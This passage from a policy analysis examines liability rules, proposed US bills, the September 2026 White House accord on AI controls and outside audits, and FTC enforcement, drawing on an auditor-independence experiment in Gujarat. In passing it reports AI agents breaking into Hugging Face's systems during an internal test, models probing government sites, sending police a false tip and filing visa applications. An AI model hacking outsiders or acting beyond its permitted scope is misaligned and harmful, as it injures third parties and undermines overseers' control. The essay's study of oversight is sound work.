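SB 53 may already give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and this gives them another. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), however, draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough safety documents reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. This is plausible for a company that does what it wrote down, since the records help prove that it took care, but a company that expects to cut corners has an incentive to document less.

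*SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow European safety requirements. Companies would probably publish more, but victims of ordinary carelessness would lose their claims.

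### Should a careful developer still pay?

American law imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous however carefully people do them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that would extend strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect in the model. The stated purpose is to put the cost on the parties whose activity creates the risk.

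The best argument for strict liability is that the developer, not the victim, controls the danger and has the evidence. A jury may never learn that an engineer raised a concern in May and nobody acted on it, but under strict liability it can find the developer liable without knowing that.

One objection is that developers would run fewer tests, including tests that reveal dangers. In the earlier example, the company cancelled tests worth $3 million to it. If those tests were worth another $20 million to the public because they showed other companies how to defend themselves, cancelling them would be a mistake. This is a real drawback, although a company could often run the test with better containment. It also seems unfair to make a few strangers bear the harm from research that benefits everyone. A government that wants more tests could help fund them.

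Another objection is that potential victims would have less reason to look for weaknesses in their own systems if developers always paid for the whole loss. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems through weaknesses that the company has since fixed. Courts can deal with this objection by reducing a careless victim's damages, as they often do in negligence cases.

Strict liability would be hardest on companies that publish their models for anyone to download. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of the model, including versions that others had modified. Many companies would probably stop publishing their best models, which supporters of the rule might welcome. But Hugging Face would have had more trouble investigating the July attack without a downloadable model.

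The model law would also cancel contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A third party can still sue the provider under such terms, but the provider may then be able to recover the money from its customer, which weakens the provider's reason to be careful. In an internal test like OpenAI's, the developer has no customer to pass the cost to.

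Because the model law covers only catastrophes, it probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or the Australian government. A large developer can more easily pay for smaller losses like theirs, so liability would be better suited to such losses.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses liability, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims as responses to harm from agents. A relief fund could cover purely financial losses without years of argument over fault. It would need to charge companies according to their record, as a car insurer does, so that careless developers pay more than careful ones.

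### The bills in Congress

Since the attacks, members of Congress have proposed several ways to hold developers liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard resembles negligence. The bill would help victims mainly by bringing unintended attacks under the hacking law. OpenAI was measuring how well its models hacked, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might, and the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

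The threat of prison might get executives' attention even where a company could easily afford the damages. Speakers at the October event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

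The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, could go further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That closely describes the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could no longer defend itself by saying that it had never wanted its agents to break in. The draft also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, allows civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger rules. Jacobs says the aim is to ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

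The sponsors are still asking for advice on the wording of the liability provision, and its value depends on that wording. If a developer could avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care, victims would still have to argue over its internal records. If the law didn't cover purely financial losses, most victims of a hack might get nothing. And unless the law also required insurance, developers would have too little reason to prevent a disaster larger than they could pay for.

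## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to control its own models and to let an outside auditor check the controls. The first deadlines fall on 31 December. Some members of Congress want AI developers to pay for harm to outsiders, but Trump has so far preferred to rely on the companies' promises.

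### What six companies signed

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

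The idea came from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces it to a state dinner the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg then approached Huang about a set of shared principles and sent other executives a draft before they met Trump.

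The accord starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It assigns no tasks to the government. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards, "They're going to police themselves," and called the accord "morally binding".

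As the National Law Review points out, the accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also doesn't define an independent auditor, specify testing methods or require companies to publish the results. The companies don't promise to notify the government or the victims when a model breaks into someone's computers, or to compensate the victims.

### Four layers, and what each company already had

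The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December the companies met government officials and agreed dates for each layer. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
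| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent organisation check the controls too | Hire the auditor by 31 December; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

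All six companies had published safety frameworks and had some controls in place before they signed. The day before the meeting, OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

The main addition is a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This protects third parties more directly than anything in the 2023 or Seoul commitments. It applies however small the damage, whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework covered only enormous disasters. It also isn't limited to models on sale, so it seems to cover an escape from an internal test, like the one in July.

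There is little evidence yet on whether the companies are complying with the accord. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Some or all of this may have happened before Anthropic signed, so it doesn't prove a breach, but it does suggest that the company had more to do to meet its commitments.

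The internal team is the easiest layer to fake. Anthropic already had an employee who oversaw its safety policy, and Google had staff who reviewed products before launch. But most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for internal audit, which means checks by staff who didn't design the controls. A company could meet the December deadline by relabeling its existing safety staff. To rule out symbolic compliance, an outsider would need to know whom the team reports to and whether it has ever delayed anything, and the accord doesn't require companies to disclose either.

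Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use outside evaluators. This layer is a bigger change for xAI, which in 2025 had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is probably the most thorough outside examination published since the accord, but METR set out to measure how fast the company's research was moving, not to audit the controls that the accord describes.

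In 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a launch. Anthropic's board usually learns of risk decisions only after they are made. The accord doesn't define an "independent" committee, which could matter a good deal at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. It also doesn't require the committee to stop a release when an auditor finds something serious.

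In September the companies promised to "empower" an internal team, and in December they were still promising to form one. Some surely had one already, but the White House announced a single set of deadlines for all six, so the public can't tell which companies have changed anything. The companies have to announce only one step, the plan for controls.

### What the auditor will check

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a developer uses software that searches its AI agents' activity logs every Sunday for signs of hacking. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computer network on a Monday and the developer finds out six days later, the auditor could still truthfully report that the control had operated as intended.

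The timetable has a similar weakness. The companies have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for settling the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check. The board committees may first meet before any auditor has reported.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than companies grading their own, but the accord's text doesn't have companies audit one another.

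Companies may also struggle to find suitable auditors. Eastland reports that administration officials have distrusted some of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. If companies avoid those evaluators to please the White House, they will have fewer experienced ones to choose from.

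### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested in Gujarat, India, whether auditors are more honest when the company they check doesn't choose or pay them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they made several changes at once:

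- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

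Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. The same firms reported more honestly when the researchers assigned them a factory than when a factory hired them, so incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. This mainly benefited the factories' neighbours, who had no say in choosing the auditors.

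The accord leaves the AI companies in roughly the position of the factories under the old system. But an American evaluator with a public reputation may have more to lose from a false report than a small auditing firm in Gujarat did, and at least one evaluator, METR, takes no payment for its evaluations. Duflo and colleagues made their changes together, so their results don't show whether random assignment alone would have been enough.

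But in some ways it is easier for an AI auditor to be lenient. An engineer can measure a factory's smoke against a legal limit, and a second engineer can check the result. AI controls have no equivalent limit, so a lenient judgment is hard to expose. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut a factory down, while auditors under the accord report to the company's own board.

The six signatories could copy much of the Gujarat system without a new law. They could pay into a shared fund, let a neutral body assign auditors, and have a second team repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would be harder with so few companies and qualified auditors, and companies would worry about showing their secrets to an auditor they did not choose. The signatories could still give up the right to dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report.

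### How a broken promise could become illegal

A company that breaks a public promise may also break the law, even though the accord isn't a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. Under its 1983 policy, the agency has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and was important enough to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

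The accord mostly describes what companies "should" do, but ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Its deadlines made it easier to enforce. A company could still argue that "robust" controls are a matter of opinion, but it would have more trouble explaining why it had no auditor on 1 January. Zuckerberg has also said that the accord aims to assure customers that the technology works as intended, which weakens any defence that a company was addressing the president and not its customers.

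The FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop the deception. These orders often last 20 years and may require regular outside assessments. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks the order. Facebook paid no fine in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in court.

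All this is poorly suited to protecting third parties. Suppose a developer falsely claims that an auditor has checked its controls, and one of its agents then steals patient records from a clinic that has never used its products. The claim misled the developer's customers, not the clinic, and the developer could argue that those customers cared about price and quality and wouldn't have switched over a risk to strangers. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims matter to buyers, which would help its case. But even if the FTC won, any refunds would go to customers, so the clinic would benefit mainly from any improvement in the developer's future behaviour.

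The agency can also act against *unfair* practices, a power that fits better and doesn't require anyone to have been misled. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a case against a company whose website let fraudsters create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. Many of the victims had never dealt with the company. The FTC might be able to bring a similar case against an AI developer whose agents attack outsiders, even without the accord. But it would have to show that the injury fell on "consumers", which could be difficult if the victim were a large company or a foreign government.

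### The investigation and the task force

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened an investigation into AI companies in the summer, before they signed, and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the accord. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI.

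In mid-October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget, the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies, and planned to question top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the investigation as covering unfair and deceptive practices. The investigation can't so far be about breaches of the accord, because the incidents that prompted it happened before the accord.

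The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Ferguson therefore helps the companies carry out the accord while his agency investigates two of them. He may learn things that help him enforce the accord, or he may be reluctant to say that an accord the president signed has failed. He has warned that companies could use safety worries to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

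Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, which held its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton and the national cyber director will lead a working group on the accord, and that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle wrongdoing. The Force is commissioning a report on AI's risks, including "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

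The Force has begun to ask companies to report incidents, which the accord omits. Emil Michael, a defence official and another vice chair, is developing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks. That week the Force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They didn't name a penalty for late reports. The planned system would inform the government, but that doesn't ensure that victims are told.

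The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Part of its job is to write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors could give the accord some force by treating companies with serious internal controls more leniently, but they might also reward well-presented paperwork.

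### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

The government had shown in June that it could pressure companies without a licensing law. An executive order that month asked developers to give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

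On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, the national security publication Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

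A company that had watched this happen would think carefully before refusing to sign an accord at the White House. But this kind of pressure doesn't reliably make companies keep their promises, because it isn't tied to those promises. A company doesn't know whether a poor audit would lead to export controls, a lawsuit or nothing. Officials could also use the same powers against a company with excellent safeguards that had annoyed them for another reason.

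The rules for reviewing models before release are also secret. The White House met the leading developers in August to discuss them, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Trump asking him to make the framework public. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

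The accord is public, so anyone can compare its text with what the companies do. The June scheme may protect outsiders more, because officials can examine a model before it reaches anyone. But nobody outside the talks can tell which dangers the officials look for or how often they have asked a company to wait.

### The Paris Call and the bills in Congress

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord.

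Signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts are an advantage over the accord. Australia might have learned about the intrusion into its Medicare website sooner if OpenAI had made and kept such a promise. The accord is firmer on testing, because every signatory has promised to hire an auditor and now has a date for doing so. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call.

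The accord itself says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Members of Congress have already drafted laws that go further. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, mentions one of the earlier ones, the bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act from June. Transformer, in its December article on the strongest bills, describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

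- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

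None of them would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and proposed banning superintelligent AI.

A regulator with the power to block a model can protect third parties in a way the accord can't, because it can act before anyone is hurt and doesn't have to show that a customer was misled. But requiring approval before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test. Evaluators working inside the company might have had a better chance of noticing it.

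Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Is self-policing good enough?

The administration argues that new restrictions would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that existing laws are enough to punish bad conduct. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, has said that securities law and other legal powers would penalise a company that ignored problems its auditors found. Shareholders could sue a listed company that hid a serious finding, but they would be claiming for the fall in the value of their shares, and people harmed by the company's model would get nothing from the case.

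The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more detailed case for the accord. It argues that a flexible promise can keep up with the technology, and that audits can reveal a flaw in a company's procedures before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong, the audits can also help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. They could therefore help third parties, who otherwise struggle to find out what a developer knew, provided the auditor records its findings and the victim can obtain the report.

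Cato also sees an advantage in letting companies choose their auditors without government licensing. The Gujarat results are strong evidence against this. Licensing has drawbacks, including delay and the chance that officials will favour established firms, but someone other than the company could choose the auditor even without it.

The accord's defenders could make the simpler argument that a weak agreement is better than none. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice, and xAI signed only one chapter, but both have now promised outside audits and board oversight. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Even weak audits at all six companies might uncover a problem like the missing monitor in OpenAI's tests, and later laws could build on the teams and procedures that the companies set up.

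Critics reply that companies with so much money at stake shouldn't choose who judges them. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that they should answer to an independent federal agency. Safety advocates quoted in the same report objected that existing law acts only after harm has happened, which seems the most serious argument against relying on it. A fine or lawsuit may be an adequate response to a stolen database, but it would be a very poor one to a disaster that killed thousands of people or bankrupted the company responsible.

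Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the accord was an attempt to look responsive without giving up the view that regulation hinders innovation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, was more hopeful and saw a shift towards admitting that the safety concerns were serious. Both could be right, since the White House may have wanted good publicity before the midterm elections while also starting to take the danger more seriously.

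Cato is also concerned that a new developer that never signed would have no duties under the accord, unless courts treated its terms as the industry's normal standard of care. The accord also leaves the president's officials free to decide what counts as "robust" and how to punish a company that falls short. Cato worries that they could abuse this freedom, and cites the export controls on Anthropic as one form that punishment might take. A law with a defined standard would give companies more certainty, and would protect the public with a duty that doesn't depend on who signed.
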